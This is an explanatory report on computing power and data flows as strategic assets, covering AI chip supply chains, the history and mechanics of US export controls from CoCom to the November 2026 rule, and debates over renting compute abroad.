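# Computing power and data flows as strategic assets in international security

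## What are computing power and data flows, and why do states treat them as strategic?

Computing power is the capacity of machines to carry out calculations. In artificial intelligence it is usually shortened to "compute", a word that also covers the hardware, namely AI chips (processors for the parallel arithmetic that AI requires) and the data centres that house them. Data flows are movements of digital information between holders or across borders, such as sending a hospital's records to a foreign server or transferring the file that contains a finished AI model.

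In recent years governments have begun to treat computing power and data flows somewhat like arms or nuclear materials. They license exports of chips, pay for chip factories at home and restrict the transfer of sensitive data to rivals. Most of these rules are American, and China is their main target.

### What goes into an AI model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists the three technical inputs to an AI model: data, algorithms and compute. Data is the raw material, such as text or images. Algorithms are the instructions for processing it, including the model's layout and training method. Compute is the computing power that carries out those instructions. All three depend on skilled people, whom the paper treats as a secondary input.

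Training builds the model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that make up its network, which start out close to random. The chips run a piece of data through the network, such as a sentence with its next word hidden, compare the network's guess with the real word, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights encode what the model can do. Developers measure the total work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts.

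Inference means running the finished model. When a user types a question, the chips apply the model's fixed weights to it to produce an answer. One answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but popular services produce so many that inference takes up most AI compute. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates of 80 to 90 percent from Nvidia and Amazon, though these are several years old. They also estimate that a single copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, whereas training an advanced one takes tens of thousands. A government should therefore find it much easier to stop a rival from training an advanced model than from running a copy of one.

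Compute draws more official attention than the other inputs partly because developers have used it so heavily. Between 2010 and 2023, the compute used for notable models doubled about every six months, a 350-million-fold increase. Chip performance per dollar took two years or more to double over the same period, so most of the growth came from developers buying more chips. They did so because a model's score on its training task improves predictably as compute, data and model size increase, a pattern researchers call scaling laws.

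### From lithography machine to cloud customer

Chipmaking has three main stages, according to *How AI Chips Are Made* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. First, a design company spends a year or longer on the circuit and produces a set of files. A factory, called a foundry or fab, then builds the circuit on a disc of silicon about 30 centimetres across. Its lithography machines shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, like a stencil, onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemicals etch the pattern into the material beneath. The fab repeats hundreds of such steps to build up the circuit in layers. Finally, in packaging, another plant cuts the disc into separate chips, tests them and encases the good ones.

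Several points along this route have only one or two firms. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, can't build them fast enough. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) put its sales for the third quarter of 2026 at €11.7 billion. ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028, but *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that demand has outrun those plans. According to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026), ASML's chief executive sees no threat from Chinese lithography makers and thinks they have made little notable progress and lack the drive to make more, though he is talking about his own competitors.

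TSMC, in Taiwan, buys ASML's machines and makes about 90 percent of the world's advanced chips. Its customers include Nvidia, the American designer with an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the market for AI chips, and Google, which designs chips for its own data centres and rents out time on those chips.

A processor also needs memory that can feed it data quickly. Three companies make this high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which carries data between them faster than ordinary packaging can. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) places the supply chain's main bottleneck in packaging in late 2024 and early 2025 and in memory after that, with the memory shortage likely to last through 2027. Fabrication limited supply less,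 despite TSMC's near-monopoly. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips took over 90 percent of high-bandwidth memory but only about 12 percent of advanced processor output. Phones and personal computers used much of the remaining processor output, so AI companies could get more by outbidding other buyers.

The packaged chip goes onto a circuit board to form an accelerator. Several accelerators make up a server, servers fill racks, and racks fill a data centre. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a 2023-era design, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Few AI developers own such a facility. Most rent from cloud providers, a business that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate outside China. The final customer may therefore be in one country and use chips in another without ever possessing any hardware.

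### Which data, and which flows

"Data" covers several things that states worry about for different reasons.

States have worried longest about personal and government data. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) singles out bulk genomic, geolocation, biometric, health and financial records of Americans, along with government-related data. The fear is that a foreign power could use such records in operations against the United States or to train certain AI systems.

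Curated training data is the data developers assemble to build models. Plain web text is plentiful, so the valuable part is what people have cleaned, labelled or written for training, including task demonstrations and ratings of a model's answers. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of $5 billion for the labelling business in 2023. Companies send much of this work to lower-wage countries, so the data routinely crosses borders through trade.

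Model outputs are the answers, code and images that a model produces for its users. They can also serve as training data. Someone with only a customer's access to a strong model can collect enough of its answers to train a cheaper model to imitate it, a technique known as distillation.

Model weights are the most concentrated of these goods. The result of months of computation on thousands of chips is stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. A thief might get it by hacking or through an insider. Some developers publish their weights, after which nobody can recall the copies.

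### Why compute is easier to control than data

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute suits government control because of four properties. It is detectable: a large cluster needs an industrial building, heavy cooling and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, since whoever holds a chip can keep others off it (by pulling the plug, if need be), and two users can't have the same capacity at the same moment. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and each type has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth. And its supply is concentrated in the handful of firms described above. The paper rates the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same four properties:

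| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Data scores poorly mainly because it can be copied. Someone who copies a dataset leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. No small group of suppliers controls access to the world's data the way ASML and TSMC control access to advanced chips. Data rates "medium" for excludability because an owner can keep it private until it is published, after which it is almost impossible to control. In the 1970s, American officials tried and failed to restrict access to another intangible good, the RSA encryption algorithm.

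These ratings are unmeasured judgements by people arguing for compute as a policy tool. The paper itself notes that a state could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that an observer who finds the building still doesn't know what its chips are computing. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, a shorter piece by three of the paper's writers (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which surpassed human experts at predicting the shapes of proteins but took under 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. A limit low enough to catch a dangerous specialised model of that size would also catch a great many harmless ones.

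The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* repeats the case for compute but observes that excludability also makes it politically contested, since some countries already deny hardware to others.

### How an export control works

The usual legal tool for denying hardware to others is the export control, a law that requires a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology to certain places or users, or for certain uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military applications.

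Export licensing starts with a list that describes items by their technical features (for AI chips, chiefly processing speed) and shows which destinations require a licence. A company that wants to ship 500 accelerators to a cloud provider abroad checks whether the chip matches an entry and, if so, whether it needs a licence for that country. If it does, the company must apply and name the end user, who will finally have the chips, and the end use, or what the end user will do with them. Officials can approve the sale, refuse it, or approve it on conditions such as a ban on resale.

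Some controls depend on the customer or the intended use, and can apply even when the control list and the destination would allow the export. BIS publishes the names of foreign organisations that can't receive most American technology without a licence. An exporter who knows that a buyer intends a forbidden use, such as work on a missile programme, needs a licence even for ordinary goods. American rules also continue to apply to many items after the first sale, so a buyer may need Washington's permission to send them to a third country. Officials call it diversion when goods go to a place or user, or are put to a use, that the licence doesn't allow. These controls rely heavily on what the exporter knows, or makes the effort to find out, about a customer it may know only through documents.

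In October 2022 the United States imposed export controls on the chips most relevant to AI and the equipment for making them, targeting Chinese organisations. It left out consumer products such as gaming chips. China has since responded with its own export controls on raw materials for chipmaking.

### What "strategic" means in practice

Governments tend to call a resource strategic when military or economic strength depends on it and someone can cut it off. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* compares compute to oil, which the United States withheld from Japan in 1941, and argues that compute is likewise valuable, scarce, concentrated and open to control. The United States had an estimated 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity in 2025 and China 15 percent. The comparison is imperfect because a country burns its oil and must keep buying more, while chips already delivered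 keep working for years, so a chip embargo takes effect slowly.

Some critics doubt that a shortage of computing power does much harm. John Villasenor, writing for the Brookings Institution after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, argued that controls had pushed Chinese firms towards more efficient methods, which would serve them well once they also had advanced chips of their own. IAPS replies that nobody treats having less compute as an advantage, since countries negotiate to import AI chips and companies use whatever they save through efficiency to build larger models. Heim and colleagues accept that progress in algorithms and hardware steadily lowers the compute needed for any given level of performance, which makes access to that level harder to control. But as long as extra compute keeps improving performance, the best models will still come from the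 few actors with the most compute. Chip controls therefore seem better suited to preserving a lead than to permanently denying a rival a particular capability.

The White House strategy of August 2026 names undersea warfare, space, and AI and autonomy as three priority areas for American dominance on the battlefield. It lists semiconductors among the technologies that agencies should prioritise to achieve that dominance.

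American controls on computing power also have economic effects, and they helped to decide who could buy Korean high-bandwidth memory when it was in short supply. Samsung shipped about $1.4 billion of this memory to Chinese customers in December 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, before new American controls nearly closed that market. American demand was rising fast at the same time, and by the second half of 2025 the four big American chip designers were buying nearly the whole world supply. Their spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

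Governments choose which technologies to call strategic, and they revise those choices. In February 2024, the National Science and Technology Council's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2024) listed 18 areas of particular importance to American national security. Under advanced computing, it included "Advanced cloud services" and "High-performance data storage and data centers". *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (Willrich, 2026) describes the August 2026 strategy as the first under that title since 1995. The strategy's new list of 14 areas omits both entries.

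Press coverage somewhat overstated this. TechRadar's *The White House says it no longer considers data storage* also described data centres as no longer "critical" in its headline, but the article noted that storage had moved to another heading. The new list includes "Data management, including storage and security" and keeps supercomputing for AI. The White House also describes the entries under each area as examples, not a comprehensive list, and it tightened the definition from technologies "potentially significant" to national security in 2024 to those that are or may become "critically important".

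Neither list sets licence requirements, so removing data centres did not free any exporter from a legal duty. Those duties come from the export rules, which are also being revised. The strategy includes commitments to update controls for new risks and drop outdated ones. In January 2026, BIS had already eased its rules on drone exports to allies with strong controls of their own.

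## How do export controls decide which chips are covered?

Regulators have usually separated restricted computers from ordinary ones by speed. Western governments did this for decades before AI chips existed, and they had to keep moving the limit.

### Computers in the Cold War

Western governments ran their embargo of the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), formed in 1949. Members kept common lists of restricted goods, including computers, and needed each other's agreement to sell a listed item to the bloc. China at first faced a harsher regime. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes the embargo under ChinCom, a parallel committee of the early 1950s, as a punitive response to the Korean War, whereas CoCom was meant for long-term competition with another superpower.

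CoCom members sometimes made exceptions for large computers, provided the Soviet buyer kept the machine to a stated civilian use and let Western staff check what it was running. In the early 1970s, Britain sold two ICL computers on such terms to a physics institute at Serpukhov, south of Moscow. Other requests failed. In 1977, the Carter administration refused to let the American company Control Data sell the Soviet weather service a Cyber 76, then among the fastest machines in the world.

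By the early 1990s American rules expressed the limit in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a figure calculated from the machine's design and adjusted for the length of the numbers it handled. HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993) reported that in September 1993 the administration raised the level below which a computer needed no licence from 12.5 to 194 MTOPS, proposed a threshold of 500 MTOPS to CoCom, and redefined a "supercomputer" as a system of 2,000 MTOPS or more. CoCom closed in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, leaves licensing decisions to each member, so no government can veto another's sale.

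From 1996 the American limit depended on the destination. Close allies could buy almost anything and embargoed states almost nothing. "Tier 3", a group in between that included China, Russia, India and Israel, had one limit for military buyers and a higher one for civilians. Presidents then raised both limits five times in less than three years:

| Announced | Tier 3, military buyers (MTOPS) | Tier 3, civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
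|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limits rose mainly because ordinary computers kept reaching them. Congress had tightened the controls in 1997, after Russian nuclear weapons laboratories obtained American computers without licences, by requiring exporters to notify the government before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. At the time that meant about 390 notices a year. Then desktop processors approached the same speed. The consultancy Gartner Group expected 4.3 million computers to exceed 2,000 MTOPS within about a year and a half, a quarter of them from foreign makers, and officials faced a possible 390 notices a day. Apple advertised its 1999 Power Mac G4 as a desktop computer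 fast enough to fall under the export controls.

A buyer could also link many slow, uncontrolled machines into a cluster that did the work of a fast one. In 2000 Congress had GAO examine whether the controls still kept militarily useful computing from countries of concern, and whether the President's justifications for raising the limits were sound. The Congressional Research Service (2003) recorded a widespread view that MTOPS no longer suited the technology, but found no consensus on a replacement. Congress could keep the measure, choose another, or abolish the controls. BIS replaced MTOPS with a different speed measure in 2006.

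ChinaTalk's verdict on CoCom is that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". That fits the decades when few firms made fast computers and the allies agreed whom to deny them to, but not the 1990s, when the Soviet Union was gone and shops sold computers fast enough to fall under the controls. As in the earlier period, a few firms now make nearly all of the best AI chips. But there is no longer a CoCom, and Washington sets most of the rules alone.

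### Scoring a chip

The current American measure is total processing performance (TPP). BIS takes the chip's maximum theoretical speed, in trillions of operations per second, and multiplies it by the bit length of the operation, meaning the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. That is more than three times the main threshold of 4,800.

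Multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes makes scores comparable across bit lengths. AI developers often use shorter numbers because the arithmetic is faster. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, twice as many as on 16-bit numbers, but multiplying by 8 instead of 16 gives the same score. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. The speeds are calculated from the chip's design, as they were for MTOPS, and real programs rarely reach them.

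When BIS introduced the control in October 2022, a chip needed a licence for China only if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Connection speed mattered because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. Nvidia's A100, the standard AI chip of the time, narrowly met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a connection speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

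Nvidia could avoid the controls by selling chips that failed just one of the conditions. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connection speed cut to 400 gigabytes per second and its processing speed unchanged. In 2023 it modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. Chinese companies could buy the H800 without a licence, even though it still scored about 15,800 for processing performance. The slower connections made large training runs less efficient, but engineers could recover part of the loss by arranging the work so that the chips exchanged less data.

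In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed condition, which brought both chips under control. It also added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. The H100 has about 814 square millimetres of silicon, so its density is about 19.4. Without such a measure, a designer could split one powerful chip into several small ones, each under 4,800, and the buyer could wire them together again. The revised thresholds for data-centre chips set a stricter and a milder level of control:

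| TPP | Performance density | Level of control |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Stricter |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Stricter |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Milder |
| 1,600 or more, but below 4,800 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Milder |

The table does not cover a chip sold for other purposes, such as gaming, if it scores below 4,800. Nvidia's best gaming card of the time, the RTX 4090, scored about 5,300 and needed a licence for China. In response, Nvidia released a slightly slower version, the RTX 4090D, which scored just under the limit.

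Nvidia designed the H20 for data centres. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below 2,400. Because its silicon is as large as the H100's, its density is about 2.9, just below 3.2. But the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100, and neither TPP nor density measures memory speed. That speed matters a great deal for inference, because the chip must fetch the model's weights repeatedly to produce an answer. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence for the H20 and for other chips with similar memory or connection speeds. By July the government had said it would grant those licences.

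Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips around specifications that the rule did not limit. The rule has still partly served its purpose of slowing training, since an H20 is far worse than an H100 for that work. A published threshold tells exporters what they can sell, but it also lets designers tailor chips to stay within it.

To score a chip made for an unfamiliar customer, a foundry has to rely partly on that customer's description of it. In January 2025 BIS therefore told foundries and packaging firms to presume that an advanced processor belongs in the stricter category and is meant for data centres, unless they can show otherwise. They could do so with a statement from a trusted designer or proof that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. (An H100 has 80 billion.) The November 2026 rule removed some of these options for designers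 who lack approved status, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered.

### How American law reaches chips made in Taiwan

An H100 can be shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in Asia without entering the United States. American export controls can still apply to it under the foreign direct product rule, which makes certain foreign-made goods subject to American export law because of how they were produced.

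Under the rule, BIS applies two tests to a foreign-made chip of a controlled type. The first is whether the chip is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself the product of such technology. Nearly every advanced chip meets this test, because almost every advanced fab uses American machines to etch, deposit or inspect layers, and most chip designers use American design software. The second test is whether the rule covers the chip's destination or recipient. If the chip meets both tests, the foreign seller needs an American licence, just as an exporter in California would.

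A chip that a Chinese company designed, a Taiwanese foundry made and a Malaysian plant packaged can fall under the rule even if it contains no American parts, because the machines and software used to make it rely on American technology. In May 2025 BIS went further and warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked breaking American law, on the grounds that the chips had probably been made using American technology without the necessary licence.

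The United States has extended the foreign direct product rule several times. It applied a version to Huawei in 2020 and added one for advanced computing in October 2022. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* added others for chipmaking equipment and particular Chinese chip factories. The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory, which brought a Korean company's sales of Korean-made memory to China under US law.

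The foreign direct product rule does some of what CoCom did, but without a vote among allied governments. Companies in an allied country can feel bound by an American restriction even if their government doesn't agree with it, because they could lose access to the American tools they depend on if they defy BIS. The rule has this effect only as long as the fabs can't replace those tools.

### From country tiers to case-by-case review

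The thresholds determine which chips are controlled, but where those chips can go depends on lists of countries, which have changed more often than the thresholds. The 2022 rule covered exports to China. The 2023 revision extended the licence requirement to a few dozen other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever they operated.

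The Biden administration's last major change was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), an alert from an American law firm, describes it as an expansion of controls on both advanced chips and model weights. It would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere and sorted the world into three tiers:

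- The United States and 18 close allies and partners, among them Japan, Britain, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, could receive chips more or less freely.
- Most other countries had an allocation of 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027. Divided by the H100's score of 15,800, that comes to about 50,000 H100s per country. Small orders didn't count towards it, and companies that met security standards could qualify for more.
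- China, Russia and the other arms-embargoed countries, along with Macau, faced refusal in nearly every case.

Before the Diffusion Rule, officials used TPP to decide whether a single chip was too powerful to export. The rule added up chips' TPP scores to limit how much computing power a whole country could import.

The rule would also have required companies to get a licence to send a model's unpublished weights to many destinations if training the model had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. Because weights can be sent abroad as a file, this part of the rule relied heavily on developers to police themselves.

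Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, according to Morrison Foerster, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it later. The text remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its policy on sales of advanced chips to China. It had been reviewing applications under a "presumption of denial", which means refusal unless there is a strong reason to approve. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory. The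 MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well over it; the B200 has a TPP of about 36,000.

An applicant must meet many conditions to get this treatment. The chip must have been on commercial sale in the United States when the rule came out. The exporter must show that American customers won't wait longer for their orders, and that the sale won't take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Before export, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test the chips there, either all of them or a sample it chooses from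 each batch.

A chip must already have been sold in the United States, so a new one designed to fit under the ceilings, as the A800 was, doesn't qualify. The volume cap allows large exports. If American customers had received a million H200s, the rule would allow up to 500,000 for China, ten times the total that the Diffusion Rule would have allocated to a typical middle-tier country over three years. Officials can still refuse any application, and the Bureau expected only about 100 more applications a year.

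The easing applied only to chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. Sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country stayed under the presumption of denial. Some exporters doubted that they needed a licence for such sales at all. The requirement dated from November 2023, but the Diffusion Rule had moved it to a different part of the regulations. Because BIS had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, it was unclear whether the older requirement still applied.

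On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, even if the buyer itself is in, say, Malaysia. The suspension of the Diffusion Rule helped sellers only on sales to other customers. The Bureau added that, "until further notice", legitimate data-centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had.

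### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the promised replacement in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. It is an "interim final rule", so it applies while the public comments on it, which they can do until 19 January 2027. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a regulation that the Commerce Department has to administer.

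The main new requirement in the BIS interim final rule is a licence for chips going to data centres that rent substantial computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also changes the country lists, restoring the licence requirements that applied before the Diffusion Rule and adding Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). These countries were added because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion from them (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

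None of these five countries is embargoed or hostile, and a licence requirement isn't a ban. A large exclusion also lets exporters send chips without a licence to a qualifying end user in Malaysia or Brazil if that user or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The exporter only has to report the shipment. An American cloud company building in Johor can therefore get chips more easily than a Malaysian competitor, which may be good security policy but also gives the American company a commercial advantage.

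The new rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the three-tier system's special licence exceptions and the control on model weights. That control had never operated in practice. Without it, the United States has detailed rules for the chips that train advanced models but no dedicated export classification for the finished weights. The new rule keeps the worldwide reach that the Diffusion Rule gave to the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, so Washington can still require a licence for a covered chip made in Taiwan and sent to Brazil.

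| Date | Change | Effect on chip exports |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP and connection-speed thresholds | Licence for China |
| October 2023 | Connection speed dropped, density added | A800 and H800 caught; more countries covered |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Worldwide licensing in three tiers |
| May 2025 | Non-enforcement | Tiers never applied |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review | H200-class chips may go to China |
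| May 2026 | Guidance on subsidiaries | Licence confirmed for Chinese firms abroad |
| November 2026 | Interim final rule | Five countries added, most of the Diffusion Rule repealed |

### Sell or withhold?

Supporters of tight limits base their case on the link between compute and AI capability. Johnson quotes BIS's stated aim in November of making it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he expected AI that outperforms nearly all people at nearly everything to need millions of chips. He argued that if China could buy them, it and the United States would have equally powerful AI, and China might pull ahead in military uses by concentrating its talent and money there. If it couldn't, the United States and its allies might gain a lasting lead.

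A simpler argument rests on scarcity. As long as suppliers can't meet demand, a chip sold to China is one that an American company doesn't get. The Gain AI Act, a 2025 bill, would have given American buyers priority for this reason, and the supply conditions in the January 2026 rule serve the same purpose.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia is the best-known advocate of selling chips to China. In May 2025 he called the export controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. He argues that China has a large part of the world's AI researchers and will build AI regardless, so the United States should want them to build it on American chips. Software strengthens this argument, because developers write programs for Nvidia's chips with its toolkit, CUDA, and moving to another maker's chips takes time and money. Withholding Nvidia's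 products gives Chinese companies a reason to switch, and gives Huawei customers whose orders fund better chips. Sales to China also fund Nvidia's research.

The administration has taken ideas from both sides. In the January rule, it presents managed sales as a way to secure American leadership in AI. In the November press release, it promises to promote "the global adoption of American technology" while blocking remote access for restricted users.

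Both Amodei and Huang have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell to them. They disagree mainly about what China would do without the chips. If Chinese factories could soon make enough good substitutes, withholding American chips would lose sales and delay China little, as with desktop computers in 1999. If they couldn't, each shipment would give China computing capacity it couldn't get otherwise. Huang's case also assumes that Chinese customers would stay dependent on American chips, but in 2025 Beijing told major Chinese technology companies to stop buying one of the chips that Nvidia had designed for them. A middle course is to sell chips a generation behind the best. This keeps some of the dependence but gives up some of the lead, and it requires officials to keep revising what counts as "behind".

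### Congress and the Shenzhen meeting

Members of Congress from both parties want the President to have less discretion over export controls. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) described Senate Democrats pressing Donald Trump over the controls when he received the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Washington in September. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included three export-control measures and that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

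The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act covers tracing chips after export, and the Match Act covers chipmaking equipment, including ASML's. None of the three bills had yet become law. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, noted that Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, which China can still receive case by case. The ban would therefore prevent the President from using the newest chips in bargaining, without cancelling the January 2026 policy.

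Support grew after a Senate hearing in early December, where lawmakers asked Huang whether he had knowingly helped advanced chips reach China. According to The Business Times, Nvidia lobbied against the Gain AI Act with White House backing, and the act was dropped from the 2025 defence package.

Diplomacy has changed little. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the day the new BIS rule took effect. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the meeting was warm but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. China's official account did not mention chip controls, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Beijing has vowed to retaliate against new curbs, but analysts there described it as content to wait. One of them, Dan Wang of the consultancy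 Eurasia Group, listed an easing of the technology embargo among China's gains so far.

The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. As part of the truce, the United States also suspended another chip restriction, a September 2025 rule that extended the Bureau of Industry and Security's blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension in November, also until 10 January.

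## Can access to computing power be controlled when the chips stay abroad?

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that American rules barred from buying Nvidia's best chips could rent the same chips in Malaysia. Its engineers could log in from Shanghai, upload their data and training program, and download the model weights some weeks later, while the chips stayed in Malaysia. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, complained that China was dodging the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy", as IANS reported in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

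### Why renting a chip was not an export

BIS had created this gap itself by how it interpreted its rules. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from an American law firm, traces the gap to a January 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity over a grid or cloud was not subject to export rules. BIS confirmed this in 2014. In its view, an export happened when someone shipped hardware or sent software abroad, or offered software for download there. A foreigner who only used a program on an American server received no export, as long as they couldn't download it and got no code, licence key or controlled technology.

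Rentals also fit badly into a licensing system built for shipments. A licence application names the end user, but a data centre's customers keep changing. An official who approves 5,000 chips for a Malaysian cloud provider in March can't know who will rent them in September, and the provider may not know either.

BIS kept some control over these services through its rules on forbidden uses. In May 2025 it warned that a company supplying chips to a cloud provider might need a licence if the supplier knew that a Chinese customer would use them to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Chinese companies could still rent computing power to train commercial chatbots.

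### Does access amount to a transfer?

In KEI's *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute*, the South Korean trade-compliance specialist ChangHee Kim argues that access to computing power can be controlled even when the chips stay abroad. An engineer with sustained, repeated use of a powerful cluster can build the same AI capability as one who receives the hardware. Kim notes that data protection law already treats access as a kind of transfer, while export law still depends on a shipment or a disclosure. American law has a partial precedent in its "deemed export" rule, which counts showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export.

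For training, Kim's argument seems right. A company that rents a cluster for three months and downloads the weights has the same model it would have trained on its own chips, and the provider can't take it back. But a company that rents can't resell the chips or take them apart to study them, and it has to trust the provider with its secrets. If it runs a finished model on rented chips, the provider can shut the service down by closing the account.

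The difference matters for military users, who rent a good deal of computing power. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. Armed forces can use such services to store and search intelligence, transcribe intercepted calls or run AI models on images from drones. China's military would probably not want to do such work on American chips in a foreign company's data centre. The more likely danger is that a civilian company trains a model on rented chips and the military later obtains the weights.

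Kim proposes a "compute quota", a limit on the total computing that one customer may use over time. An organisation that rents a hundred chips for six months to train models gains far more than one that rents the same chips for two days to test software. Kim concedes that total compute is an imperfect guide, because the result also depends on the model's design, the data and the engineers' skill.

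### Identity checks, bills and licence conditions

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify customers' identities, much as banks do. Providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and report foreign customers who were training large models that could help in cyberattacks. The presidential order behind the reporting duty set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ training operations on a cluster as fast as roughly 100,000 H100 chips.

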